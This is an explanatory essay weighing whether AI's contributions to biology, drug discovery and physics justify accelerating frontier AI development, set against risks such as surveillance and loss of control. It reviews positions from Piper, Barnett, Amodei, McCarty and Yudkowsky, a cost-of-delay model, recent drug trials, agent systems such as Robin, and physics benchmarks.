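# Do AI-Driven Advances in Biology and Physics Justify Faster AI Development? The Case, and the Trade-off with Surveillance and Other Harms

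## What is the argument, and what choice is it about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating, programming or working out the shape of a protein. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, together with the work of building stronger ones. A few companies build these systems. Scientists, executives and governments disagree about how fast frontier development should go. Those who want it to go faster mainly cite advances in medicine and science, while those who want it to go slower cite weapons, mass surveillance and the risk that people lose control of what they build.

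The case for speed runs in five steps, and any one of them could fail while the others hold.

1. AI speeds up scientific discovery. The test is what AI has done so far in biology and medicine, and what its advances in physics add.
2. Discoveries turn into treatments and useful technology. Here the question is how long a discovery takes to reach patients.
3. Those treatments save a great many lives. How many depends again on the road from laboratory to patient, since a cure that nobody can get saves nobody.
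4. Slower AI delays the treatments. That depends on what slowing AI would really cost, and on whether people can have the benefits without the harms by using narrower tools.
5. The lives lost to delay outweigh the risks that delay would reduce. This takes in how much risk the lives saved would justify, whose interests count and who must consent, how AI makes mass surveillance easier, and which other harms come from the same scientific abilities.

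Many people who want to slow AI down accept the first three steps, some enthusiastically. Most of the disagreement is about the last two.

Step five needs defending because the abilities that help in a laboratory can do harm elsewhere. They are *dual-use*, meaning that the same knowledge or technology can serve good ends and bad ones. A phone's location service, for example, helps its owner find a lost phone, but it also lets anyone with the password track the owner. A government that collects this data from every phone in the country, and has software to read it all, is conducting *mass surveillance*, the monitoring of all or much of a population without suspicion of anyone in particular. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, began as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up the search for treatments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier,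 Part 2*, recalls realising that a technology with the power of human thought could do great good and great harm, much as the mind itself can.

### Where the argument came from

In 2023, after calls for a moratorium on AI development, a Twitter user named Josh Cason objected that people with terminal illnesses had no time to wait for one. The journalist Kelsey Piper took up his objection in her essay *The costs of caution* (2023). She noted that roughly 150,000 people die every day, nearly all from causes that good enough medicine could in some sense prevent. She reasoned that AI able to do a scientist's work could turn tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers into the equivalent of hundreds of millions. Anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should then expect a good chance of one within years of such AI. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might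 be their best hope of living much longer. She still favoured going slower, because she thought the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe was too high and was optimistic about building such systems safely if people took much more time.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) accepted the premise without the reservation, writing that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and calling the resulting preventable deaths "a form of murder". A writer in Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and also raised the lives that AI could end. The first objection is somewhat weaker now, because several current proposals would hold back general-purpose models, which scientists also use.

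Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI who supports acceleration, gives the fullest recent statement of the argument in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026). He bases the case on how AI would affect people alive today, because he thinks nobody can predict effects over billions of years. To him, a year's delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but a decade's delay to cut it by one point would not.

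### What "faster" can mean

"Accelerate" doesn't specify a baseline pace. titotal, a commenter on Barnett's essay, pointed out that the word literally implies AI is moving too slowly now, and asked how fast it should go and what should change to get it there. The debate involves at least five different policies.

A government can speed up AI development through subsidies and deregulation. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), puts national laboratories, supercomputers and federal scientific data behind a platform for AI-run experiments. But the order set no defined budget, and Scientific American noted that it came amid massive cuts to federal research grants, which conflict with the aim of subsidising discovery. Trump also took credit for removing constraints on AI developers in the White House's *Promoting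 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, and refused to stifle them with "overly burdensome regulation".

Leaving the pace of AI development alone is a different policy from speeding it up, although people often confuse the two. The accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House in September 2026 comes close to leaving it alone. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. But leaving the pace alone does not necessarily keep it steady. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a government that does nothing is also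 letting AI development speed up.

Amodei himself proposes *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align them (make their behaviour match what people intend) and add safeguards, and outside evaluators would check that they had. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support work on the tools this would need. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a person can have very high hopes for medicine and still want slower frontier development.

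A *pause* goes further and halts the building of more capable AI, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Its supporters differ a good deal on who should stop and what should let them start again:

- Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, describes a pause by a single company. In the version that Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends, the company stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if its rivals do not follow.
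- Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, followed by a hard attempt at an international deal with China. If the talks failed, work would restart as slowly as the US could manage without falling behind.
- Elmore and De Simone, of the campaign group PauseAI US, would not resume work on superintelligence even once researchers had solved alignment. They suggest further conditions, including institutions that people have strong reason to trust and a broad consensus, perhaps through a global referendum.

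Irving's pause might last months, but the conditions that Elmore and De Simone list could take decades to meet, which could delay treatments for much longer.

The last option is to ban *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, while keeping narrower tools. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so official American usage now applies the word even to chatbots. But *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that the term still typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, which is the sense that matters for a ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence built in haste to kill everyone, would avoid building one and continue with gene therapy,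 cancer vaccines and narrowly focused AI. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he calls "now or never" a false dichotomy.

Barnett doubts that the narrow tools would be enough. He expects AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to do far less for human health than general agents that can take over many kinds of job, because medical progress also needs factories, supply chains and delivery. He argues that these agents are risky because they are so useful. If he is right, banning the dangerous systems would also give up most of the medical gain.

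### Comparing one year with the next

Most of these policies change when powerful AI arrives, or what condition it is in when it does. Few people propose never having it. So the right comparison is between what people would lose and gain by waiting another year, not between everything AI might ever do for medicine and everything it might destroy. Economists call this a marginal comparison. The loss is the *cost of delay*, meaning the benefits, above all lives, that people lose because a technology comes later than it could have. The gain is whatever reduction in risk the extra year brings.

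An invented example shows how far the two methods can diverge. Take a world of 8 billion people in which AI would save 10 million lives a year over the next fifty years, 500 million in all. Suppose that building it today carries a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, which is 400 million expected deaths. A year of safety work would bring the chance down to 4 per cent. A second year would find little left to fix and bring it only to 3.95 per cent. (The figures ignore future generations, and the small overlap between people whom AI would first save and then kill.)

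| Choice | Lives saved | Expected deaths in a catastrophe | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 500 million | 400 million | +100 million |
| Build in one year | 490 million | 320 million | +170 million |
| Build in two years | 480 million | 316 million | +164 million |

Going ahead at once is the worst choice in the table, although someone who compared only the totals, 500 against 400, would choose it. The first year of waiting leads to 10 million deaths but prevents an expected 80 million. The second leads to another 10 million and prevents only 4 million, so the right choice is to wait one year.

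Totals can also mislead in favour of delay. At a 10 per cent risk, the expected deaths reach 800 million, but if nobody can use a year's delay to make AI safer, the delay loses 10 million lives without reducing that risk. Those numbers would support never building AI, rather than building it a year later.

In general, a delay of *T* years is worth having when

*N* × Δ*r* > *d* × *T*

where *N* is the number of people at risk, Δ*r* the fall in the probability of catastrophe, and *d* the number of lives that each year of earlier AI would save. Barnett's two cases fit the formula. Piper's 150,000 deaths a day come to about 55 million a year, and that is the most *d* could be at today's death rate, since it assumes AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Ten percentage points of extinction risk are worth 800 million expected lives, against at most 55 million for the year's delay.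 One point is worth 80 million, against up to 550 million for a decade. Barnett himself puts the decade's toll at nearly a billion, which is hard to square with Piper's figure, but his verdict survives the correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a much fuller model on the same kind of comparison.

Δ*r* is the difficult quantity, and no one has measured it. Barnett thinks it is close to zero, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer as people used them widely and fixed the problems they found, and a halt would interrupt that process. This is a fair reading of the history, but titotal drew a different lesson from it, which is that if societies learn by adapting to a technology, they will learn less when it changes very quickly. Amodei thinks the value of a year's delay depends on when it happens. He saw little sense in pausing in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive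 anyone or to act coherently in the world, and he compares safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He at least says what people would do with the time, which a case for delay has to do.

Yudkowsky disputes the right-hand side of the formula instead. He writes that delay causes no deaths if superintelligence would kill the people it was supposed to cure. That holds only if disaster is close to certain. At a 5 per cent risk of disaster, the expected deaths from delay are still 95 per cent of what they would be with no risk.

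The comparison also assumes that a delay would end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), argues that it might not. Rapid progress depends on a surge of investment, investors scare easily, and a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. The world would then lose all of AI's benefits, not just a year of them. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear baffling. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology, and that stopping too much would do very little harm compared with stopping too little. Wolajacy's own account gives her some support, because it expects Moore's law (the long-run growth in computing power) to continue after the investment has gone, which suggests that progress would restart slowly rather than not at all.

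Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can matter. In the invented world, a one-year pause is better than building now unless the chance that it never ends exceeds about 41 per cent. The threshold is that high because a permanent stop would also remove a large risk. If the starting risk is instead 1 per cent and the year of safety work halves it, the pause is still worth having, but the threshold drops to just under 7 per cent. The smaller someone thinks the danger from AI is, the more reason they have to worry that a pause will become permanent.

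## How could AI speed up biology and medicine, and what has it done so far?

The number of lives lost to a year's delay would depend first on how much AI speeds up research. If AI made biologists 10% faster, a year's delay would lose medicine about five weeks of ordinary progress. If AI made them ten times faster, the loss would be nine years. The most detailed argument for a speed-up of roughly tenfold is Amodei's, published in October 2024.

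### A century of biology in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicted that biologists would make the progress of the next 50 to 100 years within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of what he calls *powerful AI*. This is a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can work on its own for days or weeks and can run laboratory equipment through a computer or tell people which experiments to do. Its developer could run millions of copies at once, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought such AI might come as early as 2026, or much later.

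He thinks biology advances mainly through a few discoveries that open up whole fields, usually new ways to measure living things or to intervene in them precisely. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that researchers turned into a tool for editing genes. Another is optogenetics, which lets researchers control nerve cells with light. He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year, and that together these arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. He guesses that powerful AI could make them come at least ten times as often. Ten times the normal rate for 5 to 10 years gives his figure of 50 to 100 years of progress.

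Amodei gives several reasons to think that more intelligence would produce more of these discoveries. Very few researchers make them, often the same people more than once, so skill probably matters more than a long random search. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Successful projects were often scrappy or began as afterthoughts, so a lack of money probably didn't hold the others back. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many AI systems could pursue them in parallel.

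The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In 1987, researchers noticed only a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. No experiment showed that it protected bacteria from viruses until 2007, and the clues that led there came from genome sequences that didn't exist in the 1980s. Better thinking could have saved some of those 25 years, but even a brilliant biologist in 1990 could not have reasoned from the pattern to gene editing. The repeat winners may also have benefited from their circumstances, because one success brings the money, equipment and students that make the next one easier.

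Amodei does not think that intelligence can remove every obstacle. He names four in biology:

- **Slow experiments.** Cells have to grow and reactions have to run, which can take days or weeks. Animal studies can take months and human studies years.
- **Missing data.** Biologists have plenty of measurements, but few that isolate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell.
- **Complexity.** In a system like human metabolism it is hard to work out what any one part does, and harder to change it predictably.
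- **Human constraints.** Clinical trials come with rules and paperwork, some of which he considers unnecessary.

He expects these obstacles to hold AI back less as it finds ways around them, for instance by developing cell tests to replace animal tests. They are also why he predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, although the pace is much the same. He explains that researchers have to repeat some experiments one after another, however many AI scientists are available. That delay would use up most of a single year but a much smaller share of a decade.

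### The laboratory as the bottleneck

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the science publisher Asimov Press, replied in *Levers for Biological Progress* on 1 November 2024. He shares Amodei's hopes and accepts his list of obstacles, but thinks Amodei says too little about the tools biologists would need to overcome them. McCarty concentrates on slow experiments and the complexity of cells.

Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires cloning, in which a researcher copies a piece of DNA, inserts it into a loop of DNA and puts the loop into living cells. Each step takes between several hours and a day, and the whole process can take a week. Then the cells have to grow. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, but human cells divide about once a day, and a disease like Alzheimer's develops over decades.

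Experiments also cost money. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but McCarty notes that it stopped falling around 2020. To make a protein of 1,000 amino acids, a laboratory must first buy DNA 3,000 letters long, which costs $300 at that price. If an AI system designed a thousand such proteins in an afternoon, the DNA alone would cost $300,000.

Even routine procedures go wrong in ways that software can't detect. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, the research organisation behind one of the best-known AI systems for biology. His laboratory in London spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. Rodriques concluded that people will stay involved until a robot can pick up a dish and detect an oily film that shouldn't be there.

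Biology's complexity makes it hard to replace experiments with calculation. Biologists often can't tell whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* until they try it. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 genes have unknown functions. When researchers deleted an important gene, *Akt1*, in mice, about 40 per cent of the animals died as newborns, while the rest survived and looked normal. McCarty would like to see a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments, but biologists would have to measure real cells far better to build one.

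Amodei and McCarty agree about the obstacles and differ mainly about what comes first. Amodei regards powerful AI as a virtual biologist that would invent the better tools itself. McCarty thinks biologists first need faster and cheaper experiments, partly to produce the data from which AI could learn, though he grants that AI would help biologists develop such experiments. He also thinks current speeds can be improved. The salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, so switching to it could shorten any experiment that now waits for *E. coli* to grow.

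A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law shows how much depends on this. Suppose that reading, planning and analysis take up a share *p* of a project, and that AI does them *k* times as fast, while laboratory work takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If laboratory work takes up half of a project's time, even infinitely fast AI can only double the project's speed. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if laboratory work takes up less than a tenth of the time. Amodei could answer that choosing experiments well would reduce the number needed, and that many projects could run in parallel. Running projects in parallel produces more discoveries a year, but doesn't make any one of them faster. A hundred projects also need about a hundred times the benches, robots and DNA of one, so this approach still runs into the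 costs McCarty describes.

### Predicting structures

AI's first major success in biology was predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does and which drugs can attach to it. AlphaFold learned to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, a problem researchers had worked on for decades, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei cites AlphaFold as a proof of principle but acknowledges that it is a narrow tool.

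But AI's success with protein folding may be a poor guide to how it will do in the rest of biology. According to Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, the problem suited AI unusually well because decades of laboratory work had supplied correct answers to learn from, and because proteins fold in similar enough ways across species that data from a bacterium can help predict the shape of a human protein. Data on human brain diseases don't carry over between species like that, and the most useful measurements of those diseases are also the hardest to get.

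Specialised models have kept improving since AlphaFold. Dubach (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* that IsoDDE, a system from AlphaFold's commercial offshoot Isomorphic Labs, doubles AlphaFold 3's performance on hard benchmarks. It can model how a protein changes shape to accommodate a drug and find hidden sites where a drug might attach, including one that took experimenters 15 years to find. Dubach thinks it plausible but unproven that this will produce drugs that work better. Isomorphic was aiming to start its first human trials in late 2026.

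Predicting what a whole cell will do has gone much less well. Diving into Genetics and Genomics' *AI in pharma* describes a 2025 benchmark in the journal Nature Methods that tested how well five large biological models predict a cell's response to changes such as switching off a gene. Simple linear formulas did just as well. Newer models may do better, but a virtual cell would need this ability most. Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, blames the data. As Shaywitz recounts her argument, a dataset can cover hundreds of millions of cells and still include relatively few kinds of change in relatively few kinds of cell.

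### Proposing hypotheses

General-purpose models matter more when the task is to decide what to test. Ghareeb, Chang, Mitchener and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*, published in Nature in May, describe FutureHouse's system Robin. It consists of several AI agents, meaning language models that use tools and carry out many steps by themselves. Some search the scientific literature, and one, named Finch, analyses data. The researchers asked Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, and the work went as follows:

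1. Robin read the literature and proposed a strategy. Certain cells at the back of the eye engulf debris, and a drug that made them engulf more might protect a patient's sight.
2. It suggested drugs to try. People tested these on cells in the laboratory, Finch analysed the results, and Robin used the analysis to propose the next round.
3. Ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use for other purposes, increased the effect most among the compounds tested. A second compound, KL001, also worked.
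4. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment to find out how ripasudil worked. The treated cells had raised the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells and a possible new target for drugs.

The tests in *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) included cells taken directly from human retinas. That is more persuasive than results from a long-cultured cell line, but the cells were still in a dish, and the treatment has yet to go through animal studies and clinical trials. The idea also wasn't wholly new. An earlier version of the paper, *Robin* (2025), acknowledges that others had already suggested the same class of drug for the wet form of the disease, for a different reason. It also reports that Finch depended heavily on experts to write its instructions. Robin found the kind of promising connection between existing ideas that Amodei thinks biology has too few of, but it needed people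 to guide the analysis and do the experiments.

Robin ran on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to a Nature Asia press release (2026). Both date from early 2025, and current models are far more capable. Published biology research therefore lags well behind the best available models and probably understates what agents can now contribute. Because Robin used models that already exist, a halt to building stronger ones would not take away the kind of help it gave.

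Google's Co-Scientist, which appeared in Nature on the same day, has a similar aim. Google DeepMind (2026) built it as a set of agents that use its general-purpose model Gemini to generate, debate and refine hypotheses. In one test, it proposed new uses and combinations of existing drugs to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some of these worked on cancer cells in the laboratory. Expert scientists guided the work and chose which proposals to test. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore counts the result as evidence for those particular hypotheses, not as evidence that the software can experiment by itself or that patients would benefit.

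A test can also succeed without checking an AI system's explanation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that an assay shows only whether a result occurred. In Robin's case, experiments showed that ripasudil makes eye cells engulf more debris, and that *ABCA1* becomes more active when it does. To learn whether the increased *ABCA1* activity causes the cells to engulf more debris, someone would have to block *ABCA1* and see whether the effect disappears.

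The most disputed result of 2026 came from Anthropic's biology laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude agents, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists, found an enzyme system with repeats resembling those of CRISPR. About 950 agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern around an enzyme that biologists already knew. Nobody yet knows what the system does, but Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, considers the work a major advance because the agents did most of it unaided.

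Many biologists were unimpressed. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a viral post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed the post. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had found the pattern first, and wondered whether Anthropic had learned of it from his conversations with Claude. Anthropic denies this.

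The history of CRISPR supports the critics here. The agents' finding is roughly at the stage CRISPR had reached in 1987, when researchers had found a pattern but didn't know its function. Any time the agents saved was on the first step, and most of CRISPR's 25 years came after that step. The finding could still turn out to be important, as the 1987 pattern did.

In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's announcement, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) found no verified case in which an AI agent made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without human help. People still ran the physical experiments for the systems that reasoned most independently. In Anthropic's laboratory, too, human scientists test what the agents report.

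### Designing molecules

AI can help researchers design molecules for a chosen purpose, often by combining general and specialised models. The Virtual Lab, a team of language-model agents, planned a project and used specialised protein models to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers then made 92 of the designs, and *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* cites the project because some of them bound to variants of the virus. Similar methods can design entire viruses, which could be useful in medicine but also dangerous.

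The Virtual Lab's designs were tested in the laboratory only once, at the end. Human chemists seldom work this way, because they learn most from the designs that fail. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a chosen target. Over several rounds, the agents proposed designs, received the laboratory results, diagnosed what had gone wrong and changed their strategy. The study shows that this process can work. It also concludes, much as McCarty predicted two years earlier, that physical testing has become the main bottleneck in biological discovery, because AI tools are multiplying while synthesis and testing remain slow and expensive.

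Designing a drug takes more than designing a molecule that binds to its target. The molecule also has to reach the right tissue in sufficient quantity, avoid affecting other tissues, be safe and improve the patient's condition. Shaywitz notes that public databases list more than a million molecules with known biological activity, but only thousands of drugs have ever reached the market. AI could multiply the number of known active molecules many times over without much increasing the number of drugs.

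Koller thinks the bigger problem comes earlier. She divides drug discovery into finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a molecule that acts on it, and getting the drug to patients. AI has made its most visible progress on making molecules, so companies are getting better at that, but the molecules often act on the wrong mechanism. About a quarter of the drug programmes in the 2024 pipeline aimed at just 37 targets, and the number of new targets entering the pipeline each year has fallen sharply. If companies knew of better targets, they would presumably be using them. This counts somewhat in favour of general-purpose systems like Robin and Co-Scientist, which at least work on finding mechanisms.

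### Results in patients

Rentosertib is the clearest success for a drug that AI helped to discover from start to finish. Insilico Medicine used its own specialised models to choose a target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. In a phase 2a trial in China, doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to IntuitionLabs, a drug-industry consultancy citing the published paper. The result is encouraging, but it could easily shrink in a larger study because each group had fewer than 20 people and the trial mainly tested safety.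 Insilico has registered a follow-up with 320 patients.

Two larger trials have also succeeded, but they are weaker evidence about AI. In June 2026 Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib beat an approved rival in a phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing. IntuitionLabs traces the drug's origin to physics-based simulations that began around 2016 and aimed at an already validated target. Its developers also used some machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), it is the candidate closest to US approval, with a decision due in early 2027. As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval.

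The other trial tested intismeran autogene, which Merck and Moderna make separately for each cancer patient. Software picks out the mutations in a patient's tumour that seem most likely to provoke an immune response, and the treatment trains the immune system to recognise them. The trial, described in American Pharmaceutical Review's *Merck, Moderna Phase 3 Melanoma Trial Meets Key Endpoints*, enrolled 1,137 people who had had high-risk melanoma surgically removed. Two-thirds received the treatment with Keytruda, an established cancer drug, and the rest received Keytruda alone. The companies reported that the combination significantly improved survival without recurrence. A specialised algorithm helped produce this real benefit in a large randomised trial. But the algorithm chose the targets for every treated patient, so the trial doesn't show how much worse a simpler method would have done.

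Other candidates have disappointed. A mid-stage trial of Recursion's drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels found that it was safe but found little evidence that it worked, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). A drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that Verge Genomics identified using AI never got beyond an early-stage trial. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI drugs tend to do better than conventional ones in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last into later phases.

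This pattern makes sense if AI is better at chemistry than at biology. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe and at what dose, which depends a good deal on the molecule. Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether acting on the target helps patients. According to the US regulator, about 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1 and about 33 per cent pass phase 2. Even if AI got every drug through phase 1, only about 1.4 times as many would enter phase 2, and the extra ones might well fail there. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would double the number that get past it. Shaywitz and colleagues (2026, *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*) modelled improvements at each stage and also found that success in the clinic, especially around phase 2, matters most. They described the evidence that AI has had a clinical impact as "disappointingly limited". *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack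 and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes that phrase and contrasts it with more than $40 billion of venture capital this decade.

None of these drugs came from a frontier general-purpose model, because drugs with trial results today began development years ago, before such models could do much biology. The trials are a fair test of specialised AI from around 2020, but they provide almost no evidence about what Robin's successors will achieve.

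### How large is the speed-up?

Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up biology as a whole. It has made individual steps much quicker, especially searching the literature, analysing data and proposing molecules, but checking its output can use up some of the time saved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a survey of 637 American and British scientists, which found that 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the output.

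Progress in biology may be slower than in more theoretical fields because a computer can check a proof within hours but can't check whether a drug slows lung scarring. Gusev and Bernal Neira saw this difference when they set swarms of AI agents to work with almost no guidance. In five areas of mathematics and physical science, the agents produced more notes, drafts and proofs within weeks than the two researchers could review in months. In a sixth area, which needed a laboratory, the agents could only propose experiments, and nobody had carried them out.

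AI has not yet visibly raised the overall productivity of drug research, and earlier advances are a reason for caution about expecting it to do so soon. Shaywitz observes that genomics, engineered proteins and high-speed screening each transformed laboratory work without obviously increasing the number of drugs that companies get for their money. AI might do better, because a system that can take on most of a biologist's job is a different kind of tool from a faster sequencing machine. But this is an argument about future systems, and Amodei has been fairly candid about that. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reports that in November 2026 he repeated that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, and added that "all we have are early results".

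The evidence so far therefore supports a substantial speed-up in the parts of biology done on a computer, and an unknown and probably much smaller one in the field as a whole. The tenfold figure is still a forecast, and results from 2025 and 2026 can't refute it because it applies only after powerful AI arrives. If the forecast is right, within a few years of that point biologists should be making about ten discoveries a year on the scale of CRISPR, up from one. An earlier sign would be a sharp rise in the number of experiments that laboratories can run, or a fall in the number that each discovery takes. If neither happened, McCarty's bottlenecks would still be in place, however capable the models had become.

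## What do AI's advances in physics add to the case?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, expects AI to transform physics as much as Amodei expects it to transform biology. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he wrote that triumphs like "the discovery of all of physics" would eventually become commonplace. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wondered whether, by around 2035, people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. He didn't explain how these advances would help people who are ill or poor, and a complete theory of particles would not help them by itself.

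### How physics could save lives

Physics improves people's lives mainly through energy, materials and instruments. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion* argues that clean, affordable electricity would make many other advances possible. The company has an interest in this argument because it is building a fusion reactor, but the argument is reasonable. The World Health Organization attributes roughly 4 million deaths a year to outdoor air pollution, much of which comes from burning fuel. Cheap power would also help poor countries purify water and run hospitals. However, solar panels and ordinary nuclear plants already make clean electricity, so fusion would save only the people those sources still hadn't helped when it arrived.

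New materials could mean better batteries, stronger magnets or longer-lasting implants. Physics has helped medicine most through instruments. X-ray machines and MRI scanners both came out of physics laboratories. According to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, Brookhaven National Laboratory began the collection of protein structures later used to train AlphaFold. Researchers had worked out most of those structures with X-rays. Physics therefore helped produce AI's first big success in biology, but it took decades. MRI was slow too. Physicists detected its underlying magnetic effect in ordinary matter in 1946, but nobody scanned a living person's body with MRI until 1977.

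### Calculations that take an expert a day

AI's clearest success in physics is in calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems, on subjects from the flow of air over a plate to black holes. The organisers asked specialists for hard problems connected to current research, with answers that were easy to check but impossible to guess or look up. Most contributors modified a calculation from one of their own recent papers, while others used unpublished results from their notes. The set contains no important open problems, because the organisers told contributors to publish any such results directly. They didn't exclude problems just because AI could solve them.

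In one problem, an agent must calculate when information starts to escape from a kind of evaporating black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper had worked this out for five dimensions, so the agent has to find or remember the method, adapt the equations and write a program to solve them. One of the paper's authors took about a day to solve the problem, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several.

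The agents got no hints and tried each problem once with web search and once without. A program graded their final answers, nearly all of them numbers, against the specialists' answers.

| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
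| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 each. At first it seemed to have got several more problems wrong, but the specialists rechecked and found the mistakes in their own solutions. This check would miss any error that Astra and a specialist both made, and some of the specialists had used AI. Still, two long calculations rarely produce the same wrong number by accident, so the true score is probably close to 49.

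Longer pieces of work are also quick and inexpensive to attempt. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, reports that Astra at its highest setting averaged 1.73 hours and $26.91 per task.

Yet as of October 2026 AI agents had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and Chandra and colleagues offer an explanation. A physicist has to construct a theory, choose a good question about it and turn that question into something that can be calculated before there is a problem of the kind they tested. In their experience, agents are bad at swapping a problem that is too hard for an easier one that is just as interesting, and agents asked to invent problems dwell on details that people find dull. The researchers say they can't quantify these impressions. In a talk a month earlier, *AI Reasoning in Theoretical Physics with TPBench and MadEvolve*,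 Munchmeyer (2026) also said that language models lack the robustness and depth to do much novel research.

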